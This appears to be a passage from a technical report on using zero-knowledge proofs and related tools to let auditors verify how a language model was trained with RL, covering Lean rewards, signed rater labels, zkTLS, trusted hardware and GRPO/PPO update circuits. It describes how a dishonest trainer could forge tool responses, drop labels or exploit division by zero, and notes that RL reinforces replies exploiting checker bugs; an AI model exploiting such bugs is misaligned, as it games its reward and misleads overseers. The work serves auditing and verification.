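The checker's own code can also contain mistakes. In 2026, Google published a proof that it had a faster quantum algorithm for breaking a common type of encryption, without revealing the algorithm. *microLean and macroLean* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) reports that the security company Trail of Bits found bugs in the program behind that proof and used them to forge a proof that it had an even better algorithm. RL makes such mistakes more likely to matter, because training reinforces any reply that gets a high score, including one that exploits a bug.

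### Lean proofs as rewards

In Lean, a user writes a theorem and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks every logical step. For RL, the theorem can serve as the prompt, the proof as the model's reply, and the kernel's result as the reward. The result doesn't depend on a clock or hidden tests, so the check is well suited to a cryptographic proof.

Laufer, Ozdemir and Boneh (2024) built zkPi, the first system for proving in zero knowledge that someone has a Lean proof of a public statement. They designed its circuit by hand, and it leaves out several Lean features. Wang and colleagues instead took an existing checker for the full language, nanoda, and ran it inside SP1 with small modifications. They tested it on three simple theorems:

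| Theorem | Ordinary Lean check | Proving time | Proving time with zero knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| If not-not-not-A, then not-A | 1.2 ms | 12 s | 909 s |
| n + 0 = 0 + n | 2.3 ms | 105 s | 1,144 s |
| n + m = m + n | 2.6 ms | 120 s | 957 s |

Without zero knowledge, proving takes about 10,000 to 46,000 times as long as an ordinary check. Zero knowledge adds 14 to 17 minutes, because the prover has to run SP1's verifier inside a second proof. The size of that second proof doesn't depend on the theorem, so a trainer could combine all the checks from a training step and add zero knowledge only once.

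Real theorems depend on far more material. For the results in *Imaginary quadratic fields of class number at most 2000* (2026), the Lean kernel had to check 123,010 definitions and theorems, including the parts of Lean's libraries that the proofs use. The libraries are public, so the auditor could check them once and agree on a hash. For each rollout, the zkVM program would then only have to check what the reply adds.

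A harder problem is linking the proof that the kernel checks to the model's reply. Models usually write short commands, which another part of Lean, the elaborator, expands into a complete proof for the kernel. Wang and colleagues' system starts from the expanded proof, so in RL a trainer could attach someone else's valid proof to a bad reply, or claim that a good reply had failed to expand. Preventing this requires proving that the elaborator ran correctly too, and nobody appears to have measured how long that would take.

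The elaborator can also run arbitrary code. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) warns that a submission can use this to bypass the kernel, so its grader compiles each submission in a sandbox without network access and then rechecks it from scratch with the kernel. The grader also confirms that the submission proves exactly the stated theorem and uses only permitted axioms. A provable Lean reward would need the same checks and a way to publish a rejection when any of them fails.

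### When an auditor can rerun the checker

An auditor who can see the prompts, replies and tests doesn't need a zkVM proof of the scores. The trainer can open its commitments to the replies, and the auditor can run the checker on them. For small checks, this is faster than verifying a proof. Wang and colleagues' verifier takes 58 to 292 milliseconds, while Lean checks the same theorems in less than 3 milliseconds. In *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note that auditors can often obtain or reimplement the checker for mathematical tasks. To audit the scores in a training run, though, a reimplementation would have to agree with the original even on badly formatted answers.

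The proof becomes useful when the auditor isn't allowed to see the data. Liu and colleagues point out that prompt sets are often private and commercially valuable. The replies can be valuable too, because a competitor could train its own model on them. To keep this data hidden, the developer needs the slower, zero-knowledge version of the proof. Despite the name, zkVM proofs aren't always zero-knowledge. Allen and colleagues note that people often use "ZK" for proofs that are merely short.

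## Human raters and live environments

A trainer can prove what an answer checker returned because the checker is a program, but a rater's preference or a live web page doesn't come from any program that the trainer could include in the relation. These data enter the proof as inputs, and however fast the prover is, the proof shows only that the declared outputs follow from them.

### Inputs from outside the computation

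Theorists model an outside source as an oracle, a black box that a program can query but the prover can't write out as a circuit. *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (2026) describes the basic attack, in which a cheating prover changes the oracle's answer to one query and runs the rest of the computation honestly. Every step passes verification, so the verifier might have to repeat every query to find the false answer.

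Repeating the queries could also reveal data that the prover wants to hide. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) proves that some computations with an oracle can't be verified in zero knowledge, even if the proof can be long and slow to check.

Both papers get around this by having the oracle sign its answers. Anyone can check a digital signature with a public key, but only the holder of the matching private key can produce it. The prover shows inside the proof that every answer has a valid signature, so the verifier doesn't need to query the oracle. But the verifier has to trust the signer to sign only genuine answers and keep the private key secret, and the signer sees every query.

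Proofs of training on fixed data already rely on outside guarantees like this. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) notes that assurance of the dataset's authenticity has to come from external authentication, trusted sources or additional proofs. *ZKPROV* (2025) provides a proof that a model's dataset came from an approved source, but it doesn't cover how the developer trained the model.

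### How raters produce preference labels

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) introduced InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF. OpenAI chose raters with a screening test, gave them detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. These raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, compared with 77.3% for a separate group that hadn't taken the screening test. Honest raters therefore disagree on about one comparison in four, so an auditor can't treat an unusual label as a sign of cheating.

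More recently, Wang, Zeng and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) collected labels for about 40,000 pairs of replies for *HelpSteer3-Preference*. Two outside companies supplied more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions. Three to five raters compared each pair on a scale from −3 (the first reply is much better) to 3 (the second is much better) and wrote a short justification. They could search the internet but not use language models. For each pair, Nvidia kept the three labels that agreed best, dropped the pair if those three differed by more than 2 points, and otherwise rounded their average. The agreement score was 0.89 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), which is high partly because Nvidia had removed the outliers.

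Some developers also show raters a model's assessment of the replies first. ByteDance's *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes using reward models to rank replies in advance to guide the human raters. A rater who accepts the suggested ranking without reading the replies produces the same label as one who reads them carefully and agrees.

### What a signed label can show

Suppose the labelling company registers a public key for each rater. The rater signs the prompt, both replies in the order shown, and the label. The developer commits to all the signed labels before training. A proof can then show that:

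- the label existed before training began;
- the holder of a registered key signed it for exactly these two replies;
- the declared filter turned the raw labels into the final one;
- the training run used that final label unchanged.

The developer has to make the commitment in advance because nobody can reliably reconstruct the dataset afterwards. Akgül and colleagues cite research showing that statistical tests on a finished model can neither confirm nor refute that it was trained on a particular record.

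Any change to the text after labelling invalidates the signature. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) describes the same problem with cameras that sign photographs. Cropping a photograph invalidates the camera's signature, and if editing software signs the new version, everyone has to trust that software. A developer that strips formatting from the replies could instead prove the edit in a zkVM.

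The developer could also leave out labels. Suppose five raters score a pair of replies −2, −2, 1, 2 and 2. Nvidia's rule keeps 1, 2 and 2, which average to 2 after rounding, so the second reply wins. If the developer withholds one of the 2s, no three of the remaining labels lie within 2 points of each other, and the pair drops out of the dataset. The four remaining signatures are still valid. To prevent this, the labelling company could sign a list of the raters assigned to each pair before they start, and the proof would have to account for everyone on the list.

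None of this shows that a competent person read both replies and answered sincerely. A rater could lend the key to someone else, click at random or ask a chatbot. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026). Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had seen workers use language models.

Cheating is even harder to detect in preference labels. Researchers often recognise machine-written answers by their style, but as *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) points out, a choice from a short list has no style to examine. Checking whether raters agree doesn't solve the problem either. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that language models agreed with human annotators about as often as the annotators agreed with each other, while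 crowd workers agreed with the annotators less often. A rater who copies a chatbot's answers could therefore look more reliable than a sincere crowd worker.

The labelling company can test its raters, interview them or watch them work, and sign a statement that it did so, but the proof has to take that statement as another input. The company also has to be independent of the developer, because a developer that registered the keys itself could invent all 6,400 raters.

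DPO doesn't need the sampling and scoring proofs that RLHF does, but it has the same limits here because both methods depend on raters' labels.

### A rollout with three tools

RL also takes inputs from outside when the policy is an agent, a model that uses tools such as a search engine. The software pauses the model when it writes a complete tool call, adds the tool's response to the text and lets the model continue. A rollout might look like this, with illustrative token counts:

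| Text | Source | Tokens | In the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "How much are three tickets for tonight's 8 pm film at the Rex?" | Prompt set | 20 | No |
| Reasoning, then a search for "Rex cinema tickets" | Model | 40 | Yes |
| Five search results | Search engine | 600 | No |
| Reasoning, then a request to open the cinema's ticket page | Model | 30 | Yes |
| The page's text, with a price of €9.50 | Cinema's website | 900 | No |
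| Reasoning, then code that computes 3 × 9.5 | Model | 30 | Yes |
| 28.5 | Python sandbox | 5 | No |
| "Three tickets cost €28.50." | Model | 20 | Yes |

The model wrote only 120 of the 1,645 tokens. The training software masks the rest, leaving them out of the loss. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues, 2026) explains that without the mask, training would teach the policy to predict text it didn't generate.

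The masked tokens still affect the probability of every later token, so a trainer who can forge them can steer the update. Suppose the trainer dislikes the reasoning in one rollout and changes the price on the page to €19.50. The model correctly computes €58.50, the scorer checks this against the real price and gives a 0, and the update makes the reasoning less likely. A proof that the model sampled its 120 tokens would still pass, because the model did sample them given the forged page.

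The trainer must not be free to choose the mask either, because it could then write a passage by hand, label it as a tool response and avoid the sampling check. The relation should allow returned text only after a complete tool call and require that text to match the recorded response.

Some training recipes also require the proof to identify which version of the policy generated each turn. In *AgentRL* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the actions in a single rollout can come from current and older versions of the policy, chosen at random. That choice needs outside randomness for the same reason that token sampling does.

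### Why an auditor can't replay it

An auditor with the weights and the seed could regenerate the first 40 tokens, but would then need the response the search engine gave during the original rollout. A day later, the ticket page would no longer list that night's film. The agent's actions can also change the environment. If the agent buys the last ticket in one rollout, the film will be sold out in the next.

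In *OpenWebRL* (2026), Yang, Wu and colleagues trained an agent on live websites and had to handle changing pages, pop-ups, redirects, bot detection and network failures. Repeating the queries immediately would also be expensive. In *OffSeeker* (2026), 50 steps of RL with live search cost about $350 in fees, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes.

Developers could use five substitutes for a replay. The table shows which returned tokens in the example each one could tie to a source:

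| Substitute | Search results (600) | Ticket page (900) | Code output (5) | Who or what the verifier must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed responses | If the search engine signs | If the cinema signs | No | The two websites |
| zkTLS (a third party joins the encrypted connection) | Yes | Yes | No | The third party and the websites |
| Trusted hardware (a chip signs a report of the code it ran) | Yes | Yes | Yes | The hardware and the websites |
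| Recorded snapshot | Yes, from an old index | Yes, with an old price | No | Whoever made the recording |
| Simulation by a language model | Yes, but invented | Yes, but invented | Yes, but possibly wrong | No outside source |

The code output doesn't need a substitute, because a zkVM can prove it.

### Signed responses and zkTLS

If the cinema's website signed the request and the page together, the trainer could check the signature inside the proof. Few websites do this. Most use TLS, the standard encryption for web connections, but a saved TLS session doesn't prove to anyone else what the website sent. Once the connection is open, both sides hold the same secret keys, so the trainer could have written the website's messages itself. Allen and colleagues describe TLS-N, a version of TLS that adds signatures, but every website would have to upgrade to it.

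zkTLS works with existing websites. The approach goes back to *DECO* (2019), and according to *πCreds* (2026), several implementations are already in commercial use. In one common version, a third party called a notary helps to run the connection:

1. The trainer and the notary open the connection together, each holding part of the secret keys. The website sees an ordinary visitor.
2. The trainer receives the page and commits to it. The notary can't read the page, but the trainer can't forge the website's messages without the notary's share of the keys.
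3. The notary signs the commitment.
4. The trainer proves that the returned tokens came from the committed page.

*Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes checking the session record inside a zkVM, which could connect it to the other proofs in a training step.

The verifier has to trust the notary completely, as *A Comprehensive Review of TLSNotary Protocol* (2024) warns. A notary that colluded with the trainer could sign sessions that never happened. In *VET Your Agent*, Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) suggest splitting the notary's role among independent organisations or running the notary on trusted hardware, which made their sessions about 12% slower.

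When Grigor and colleagues tested a notary on calls to language models, it added 0.6 to 1.1 seconds to the first message. By the 32nd message, calls took about two to eight times as long as direct ones, because each call sent the whole conversation again. Search queries are short, so their delay should stay close to that of the first message. The agent that Jayadas and colleagues trained made about 6.6 searches per rollout at the start of one run, with 320 rollouts per step. Searching the live web through a notary would have added only four to seven seconds to each rollout, but the notary would have had to handle about 2,100 sessions per step. The largest sessions that Grigor and colleagues tested carried only 64 KB in each direction, which is too little for many web pages.

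zkTLS covers the data that the website sent, which may not be what the model saw. The agent in Yang and colleagues sees a screenshot of the page and a short message about what changed after its last action. A proof would have to cover how the browser produced both. Extracting text from a page is a reasonable job for a zkVM, but drawing the page takes far more computation.

Authentic data can also be false. A trainer that owns the cinema's website, or can edit the page, could get a valid proof of a false price. Grigor and colleagues note that their system doesn't prevent someone from reusing old responses or leaving some responses out. A trainer could search ten times and keep the results it prefers. To prevent this, the notary could give each request a number based on the step, prompt, rollout and turn, and sign only one response per number.

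zkTLS can also help when another company's model scores the rollouts. Yang and colleagues made 43,200 calls to GPT-4.1 for judgments in a typical training run. A notary could show that OpenAI's server returned each verdict, though not that GPT-4.1 produced it.

### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that isolates a program's memory from the rest of the machine, and even from the machine's owner. It signs a report that contains a hash of the code it is running. A TEE could fetch the ticket page, convert it to text, run the Python code and issue one report covering all three steps. Grigor and colleagues found that fetching data through a TEE made calls take only about 1% to 20% longer.

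An outside company could also host the whole environment in a TEE. The trainer would need evidence that it had connected to the approved code. Attested TLS provides this evidence by tying the TEE's report to the encrypted connection. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) presents a way to do this without modifying the hosted service.

The main weakness is that the trainer may own the machine. Someone with physical access and enough time might extract the signing key and sign reports for an environment that never ran. *TEE Anchor* (2026) tries to limit physical attacks by having an organisation endorse particular machines. In RL, the auditor or another independent body would have to endorse them, preferably choosing machines outside the developer's buildings.

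### Recorded snapshots

If the agent uses a fixed copy of a live environment, the copy's responses are outputs of a computation. For example, Jayadas and colleagues let their agent search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The trainer can commit to that copy and prove each search.

Proving the search may take little work. The copy has about 21 million passages, each represented by 768 numbers. Comparing a query with all of them takes about 16 billion multiplications, roughly as many as the 0.8-billion-parameter policy needs to process 20 of the 1,645 tokens in the example rollout. The prover would also have to run a small network that converts the query into numbers and show that the search returned the passages that scored highest. This estimate counts operations and isn't a measured proving time.

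Jayadas and colleagues used a faster, approximate search, which found 96% to 99% of the passages that an exact search would rank in the top ten. The relation therefore has to specify the search index as well as the text.

The developer must commit to the snapshot before training so that it can't forge a page in response to a particular rollout. It could still plant false pages in advance, but with Wikipedia, an auditor can compare the snapshot with a public copy. A log of live responses is weaker evidence because the developer could have edited it before committing to it.

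An offline snapshot can't fully replace the live web for training an agent. The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes an Alibaba agent whose developers experimented on an offline copy of Wikipedia. They used live tools for the final training because the copy covered too little and differed from real conditions.

Interactive websites respond to clicks and change as the agent uses them, so a collection of pages is not enough. *WebArena-Pro* (2026) provides self-hosted websites that could also be used for training, and *TimeWarp* (2026) packages websites as they looked in different periods. If serving and displaying a page takes one second on an ordinary core, proving it in a zkVM would take about 155 seconds at the speed Sun reported for OpenVM. A rollout with 30 pages would take about 77 minutes to prove. It would be far easier to run the website in a TEE or let the auditor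 rerun it with a fixed clock and fixed seeds.

### Simulated environments

A language model can simulate the environment. In *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model simulates the tasks, the user, the tools and the judge. The trainer can then prove the simulator's tokens the same way as the policy's, again with outside seeds. With a policy as small as the one Jayadas and colleagues trained, proving the simulator's text would take about ten times as much work as proving the policy's.

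Such a proof covers the whole computation, but it doesn't show that the simulated cinema behaves like a real one. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports that agents trained in entirely fictional worlds still improved at real search tasks. But *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) warns that a simulator's responses drift from those of any real environment when the agent explores situations that the simulator never saw in training. A developer would have to test for this drift on real tasks.

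### Hidden retries and failed requests

When training uses live websites, the verifier also needs to know about responses that the trainer left out. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes devices that hash all the traffic entering and leaving a data centre. An auditor can later ask for the data behind any hash. If the developer misreported 0.1% of the records, checking 3,200 at random would have a 96% chance of revealing it. Hidden searches would therefore leave traces if someone monitors the building and no traffic bypasses the devices.

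This record would also help with failed requests. A recipe might drop a rollout if the ticket page never loads. A notary can't sign a page that didn't arrive, so a trainer could fake a failure to get rid of an unwanted rollout. The record could show that the request went out and no response came back, but not whether the trainer had arranged for someone outside to block the response.

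## The GRPO and PPO updates as arithmetic circuits

After proving which replies the policy generated and how each one scored, the trainer has to prove that the new weights follow from those replies and scores. VeriLoRA already proves a backward pass and a weight update for a fixed example, and an RL update can reuse both. The RL prover also has to compute from the scores how strongly to raise or lower each token's probability, and track weight changes too small for ordinary 16-bit numbers.

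Lambert gives the objective that GRPO maximises for each prompt, which in this report's notation is

J = 1/G × Σ over replies of 1/|y| × Σ over tokens of [min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − β × D]

The policy generates G replies to the prompt. A reply y has |y| tokens and one advantage A, shared by all of them. The importance ratio ρ is a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest limit, and ε is often 0.2. D measures how far the policy has drifted from the reference model, and β is the weight on D.

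The weights depend only on the gradient of J, and the gradient has a simpler form. Each token contributes the gradient of its log-probability, as in supervised training, multiplied by a coefficient:

c = [f × ρ × A − β × (1 − u)] / (G × |y|)

Here f is 0 if clipping zeroes the token's policy-gradient term and 1 otherwise, and u is the token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy. The prover can therefore compute one number per token and then prove an ordinary backward pass with those numbers as weights.

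### The square root in the advantages

Suppose four replies score 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 1/4 and the variance is (9/16 + 1/16 + 1/16 + 1/16)/4 = 3/16, so the standard deviation is 0.433. Each reply's advantage is its score minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation, which is 0.75/0.433 = 1.732 for the correct reply and −0.25/0.433 = −0.577 for each wrong reply.

A circuit can only add and multiply, so the prover computes the square root and the divisions elsewhere and uses the circuit to check them. Multiplying everything by 4 removes the fractions, which leaves advantages of 3/√3 and −1/√3. At a scale of 1,000, the prover supplies 1,732 as the root of 3 and shows that

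1,732² = 2,999,824 ≤ 3,000,000 < 3,003,289 = 1,733²

with two range checks. (A looser check that the square is close to 3,000,000 would also accept −1,732, and this would reverse the sign of every advantage.) For the divisions, the prover shows that 3,000,000 = 1,732 × 1,732 + 176 and −1,000,000 = −577 × 1,732 − 636. Both remainders lie between −866 and 866, half the divisor, so 1,732 and −577 are the correctly rounded advantages.

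With scores of 0 and 1, the advantages depend only on how many replies were correct, so for 16 replies a table with 17 rows could replace the calculation. Scores from a reward model need more care because their squares can exceed the field size. At a scale of 1,000, a score of 25.75 becomes 25,750, and the sums for 16 such replies reach about 80 times the size of Sable's field. An equation can then be true of the remainders but false for the actual numbers. Solberg gives an example from the normalisation layers of a language model, where 130,050 × 16,384 leaves a remainder of only 32,767, so a prover could pass off a large number as a small one. Sable prevents this with an extra range check on the input. In GRPO, the prover could also keep the squares small by first subtracting the same constant from every score in the group, which leaves the advantages unchanged.

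None of this takes much computation. A step with 128 prompts and 16 replies to each needs 128 square roots and 2,048 divisions, while the sampling proof for a single long reply needs about 100 billion lookups.

The relation must specify the formula, because "standard deviation" has two common meanings. PyTorch, a widely used training library, divides by G − 1 instead of G by default, which changes the advantages in the example to 1.5 and −0.5. Lambert also describes a variant called Dr. GRPO that omits the standard deviation, because dividing by it gives extra weight to prompts that the model almost always or almost never gets right. In this variant, the advantages are 0.75 and −0.25, and the prover has no square root to check.

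### When every reply scores the same

If all four replies score 0, the formula gives 0/0. A circuit that checks only that the advantage times the standard deviation equals the score minus the mean would then check that A × 0 = 0, which is true for any A. A dishonest trainer could give four wrong replies an advantage of 1,000 each and still produce a valid proof. If a circuit requires the remainder to be strictly smaller than the divisor, even an honest trainer could never finish the proof, because no remainder is smaller than zero.

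Training software usually avoids dividing by zero when all the scores are equal by adding a small constant to the standard deviation, which makes the advantages 0. But at a fixed-point scale of 1,000, a constant of 0.0001 rounds to zero, so the divisor is still zero. It is safer to have the prover show that the scores are equal and then set the advantages to 0.

*Learning from Own Solutions* (Shan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) picks one reply at random from each group in which every reply failed, then gives the others a small bonus or penalty according to how much they differ from it. A proof of this recipe would need extra forward passes to compare the replies and outside randomness to pick the reply.

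### Log-probabilities and the importance ratio

To compute ρ, the prover needs the log-probability of each token under two sets of weights. A token's log-probability is its score minus the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the scores of all tokens in the vocabulary. In the earlier example with scores of 2, 1 and 0 for "yes", "no" and "maybe", the log-probability of "no" is 1 − log(7.39 + 2.72 + 1) = −1.41.

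The sampling proof already covers a sum of exponentials, but Sable's rounded token weights are too coarse for individual probabilities. A token that scores 8 below the top one should have a weight of 4,096 × e^−8 = 1.37. The table rounds this to 1, which makes the probability 27% too low. The prover can avoid most of this error by using the token's score directly and using the table only for the total.

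On the first gradient step after sampling, the current policy is still the one that generated the replies, so ρ is 1 for every token, clipping never applies, and the prover can leave out the ratio. The gradient still isn't zero, because changing the weights would change the numerator of ρ but not its denominator. Without a drift penalty, the coefficient is A/(G × |y|). This shortcut only works if both probabilities are computed with the same arithmetic, and they often aren't when separate programs do the sampling and the training.

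Developers commonly take one to four gradient steps on each batch of rollouts, according to Lambert. From the second step on, the ratios differ from 1 and the full formula applies. This adds little work, because the sampling proof already contains the old scores and the backward pass needs the new ones. Taking more gradient steps per batch also reduces the number of rollouts to prove for the same number of updates.

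### A gradient that jumps at the clipping limit

Clipping stops training from pushing a token's probability too far in one direction. With ε at 0.2, the cases are:

| | ρ below 0.8 | ρ from 0.8 to 1.2 | ρ above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | Full gradient | Full gradient | No gradient |
| Negative advantage | No gradient | Full gradient | Full gradient |

For a token from the correct reply with an advantage A of 1.732, f × ρ × A is 2.078 if the ratio ρ is 1.1999 and 0 if ρ is 1.2001. A difference of less than 0.0002 in log-probability therefore determines whether the token has its full effect on the weights or none.

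The circuit itself is simple. At a scale of 10,000, the prover supplies f and shows that it is 0 or 1, and that

f × (12,000 − ρ) + (1 − f) × (ρ − 12,001)

is not negative. For a ratio of 11,999, f = 1 gives 1 and passes, while f = 0 gives −2 and fails. For 12,001, f = 0 gives 0 and passes, while f = 1 gives −1 and fails. A ratio of exactly 12,000 counts as inside the limit here. The declared recipe has to settle that case too, because exact ties happen far more often with rounded integers than with floating-point numbers.

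Clipping is a problem for proofs that tolerate small errors. Suppose a proof allows any ratio within 0.003 of the correct one, the tolerance that Akgül and colleagues allow for softmax. A trainer could then choose whether to treat any token with a ratio between 1.197 and 1.203 as clipped. Checking J wouldn't reveal this, because J is almost the same either way. The two tokens above contribute 1.1999 × A and 1.2 × A to it. So a proof that the loss is correct to three decimal places does little to show that the update is correct.

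The trainer has no such choice under an exact proof, but an exact integer model will still clip different tokens than the floating-point original. Sable's scores come in steps of 1/256, and a change of one step in a token's score can change its ratio by about 0.4%, more than 20 times the gap between 1.1999 and 1.2001. As with sampling and reward scores, the developer has to train with the integer version from the start.

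The table of exponentials also has to cover very large ratios, because nothing limits the ratio from above when the advantage is negative. A token whose probability has risen from 0.001 to 0.5 has a ratio of 500, and its coefficient is 500 times the usual size. If the circuit's number range stops at 100, an honest trainer can't prove the step.

Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), another variant that Lambert describes, uses one ratio for the whole reply, which is the exponential of the average token log-ratio. The prover makes far fewer comparisons, but each one determines whether thousands of tokens contribute to the gradient.

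### The drift penalty and the length of the reply

GRPO software usually estimates the drift D from the sampled token alone, as u − log u − 1. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the reference model gives it 0.4, then u is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, D is 0.023, and the penalty subtracts 0.2 × β from the token's coefficient (before the division by G and the length). The penalty adds one exponential per token, but the reference model's forward pass adds more work. The prover can't do this pass in advance, as it can in DPO with fixed pairs, because every rollout is a new text. Recipes that drop the penalty avoid this work.

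Dividing by the length of the reply makes the coefficients very small. If the correct reply in the example has 500 tokens and the wrong ones have 1,000 each, the coefficients on the first step are 1.732/2,000 = 0.000866 and −0.577/4,000 = −0.000144. At a scale of 1,000, the first rounds to 0.001 and the second to 0, so the wrong replies would have no effect on training. The circuit needs a scale of a million or more here, or it has to add up the gradients before dividing.

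### The backward pass over a whole batch

The backward pass carries the coefficients back through the network. VeriLoRA's methods cover its operations, but training every weight requires more of these operations. For each weight matrix, the prover needs an additional matrix product that sums the contributions of every token in the batch. With 2,048 replies of 4,000 tokens, the sum for each weight has 8.2 million terms.

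Sumcheck handles the gradient sum, which has 8.2 million terms, in 23 rounds. The size of the total is a bigger problem, because adding that many products of 8-bit integers can give a result far too large for Sable's field. Solberg limits each sum in the model's linear layers to about 33,000 terms for this reason. Under the same limit, the gradient sum would have to be split into 250 blocks, with a rounding step or a wider number format to combine them. Gradients may also need more than 8 bits. Xia and colleagues list as an open question whether the integer formats that suit provers are accurate enough for training, as they seem to be for inference.

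### What PPO adds

PPO's value model, usually another copy of the language model, predicts the final reward after each token. A token's advantage depends on whether the predicted reward rose after that token.

Most PPO recipes compute this with generalized advantage estimation, which works backwards from the end of the reply. For each token t, with reward r_t and value prediction V_t,

δ_t = r_t + V_(t+1) − V_t

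A_t = δ_t + λ × A_(t+1)

where λ is a constant between 0 and 1, and both V and A are 0 after the last token. (The general formula also discounts later rewards, but Lambert notes that RLHF usually doesn't.) Suppose a reply has three tokens, the value model predicts 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, the final reward is 1 and λ is 0.95:

| Token | V | δ | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8 | 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.39 |
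| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 | 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.39 = 0.47 |

The trainer has to compute the advantages in order, but the prover can commit to the whole column and prove at once that every neighbouring pair satisfies the formula. Each multiplication by 0.95 needs rounding, but each step back through the sequence shrinks the error carried over by 5%, so the total error never exceeds 20 times the maximum error from a single rounding.

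The value model takes far more work to prove than the recursion. It needs a forward pass over every rollout to produce the predictions. It also has its own loss, typically half the squared difference between the prediction and the reward that followed. The proof must therefore cover a second backward pass, optimizer and set of weight commitments. If the value model is as large as the policy, it roughly doubles the work of proving the update. Some implementations also clip the value predictions, which creates a second place where a tiny difference can switch a gradient on or off.

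PPO recipes traditionally subtract the drift penalty from each token's reward instead of adding it to the loss. The reference model's probability for each token then affects the advantages of all earlier tokens, so the prover can't treat the penalty as a separate term.

### Adam's running averages

The last part of the update turns gradients into new weights. Adam is AdamW without the step that shrinks each weight. With m and v for its running averages of the gradient g and of g², and apart from a correction for the first steps, the update for a weight w is

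m′ = b₁ × m + (1 − b₁) × g

v′ = b₂ × v + (1 − b₂) × g²

w′ = w − η × m′/(√v′ + 10⁻⁸)

where η is the learning rate and b₁ and b₂ are constants such as 0.9 and 0.999. If the gradient stays the same for long enough, m′ equals g and √v′ equals its size, so the weight moves by about η per step however large or small the gradient is.

*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) proves that an Adam step cannot exceed 10 × η with these constants, or 1.41 × η with b₂ = 0.95, a value many language model developers use. This gives the circuit a fixed range for the size of each update.

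The running average of squares has a much wider range. *Do We Need Adam?* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of √v during RL, with a spread across weights of about 2 × 10⁻⁷. The square of a number that size is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴. If the circuit rounds this to zero, the update divides by 10⁻⁸ instead of 2 × 10⁻⁷ and becomes about 20 times too large. The prover can avoid this by storing each average as a 16-bit number times a power of two. Solberg does the same for inverse square roots in normalisation layers.

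Adam needs a square root and a division for every weight, but only once per step. If the two together take ten lookups per weight, a model with 32 billion weights needs 320 billion lookups, about as many as it takes to prove three 4,096-token replies. This adds little to the proof of a step with 2,048 rollouts.

RL may not need Adam. Mukherjee and colleagues replaced it with plain gradient descent, the rule that VeriLoRA already proves, and trained three models of up to 8 billion parameters with GRPO. With long replies, Qwen3-8B averaged 70.0% on six tests after training with gradient descent and 69.5% with Adam. For the 1.7-billion-parameter version, the figures were 56.8% and 58.2%. In RL, each new gradient had almost no consistent alignment with Adam's running average of gradients, whereas in supervised training the two were nearly parallel, so the average may contribute little in RL.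 Plain gradient descent needs a much larger learning rate, and these are fairly small models, so a developer would have to test it on its own model. If it works, the prover can drop both of Adam's running averages and all the square roots and divisions.

### Updates too small for 16-bit weights

Developers usually run language models with weights in BF16, a 16-bit format. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) notes that BF16 keeps only 7 bits for the fraction. The gaps between neighbouring values grow with the size of the number. Between 1/64 and 1/32, the gap is 1/8,192, or about 0.00012, which is much larger than a typical RL learning rate of around 0.000001.

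BF16 can represent a weight of 0.02002, but the next value up is 0.02014. An update that should raise the weight to 0.020021 therefore rounds back to 0.02002, and the same happens at every later step. A circuit that stored only BF16 weights would correctly prove a training run in which this weight never changed.

Training software therefore keeps a second copy of the model, called the master weights, with 32 bits per weight. It adds the updates to this copy and rounds the result to BF16 before each forward pass. In the example, the BF16 weight would change after about 61 updates in the same direction. Miahi and Belilovsky trained five models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters with a learning rate of 0.000003 and found that about 99% of the BF16 weights stayed the same from one step to the next, even though about 99% of the gradients weren't zero. The changes add up over a long run. In one 1.5-billion-parameter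 model described in *The Path Not Taken*, only 36.3% of the BF16 weights were the same after RL as before.

A proof has to follow both copies. With M for the master weights, Q for the rounded ones and S for the optimizer's running averages, the relation for a step becomes:

- Q = Round(M)
- y = Sample(Q, x, randomness)
- g = Gradient(Q, x, y, a)
- (M′, S′) = Adam(M, S, g)

The master weights can still fit in a small field. In units of 10⁻⁸, a weight of 0.02 becomes 2,000,000 and an update of 0.000001 becomes 100. Sable's field can represent weights between about −10 and 10 at this scale.

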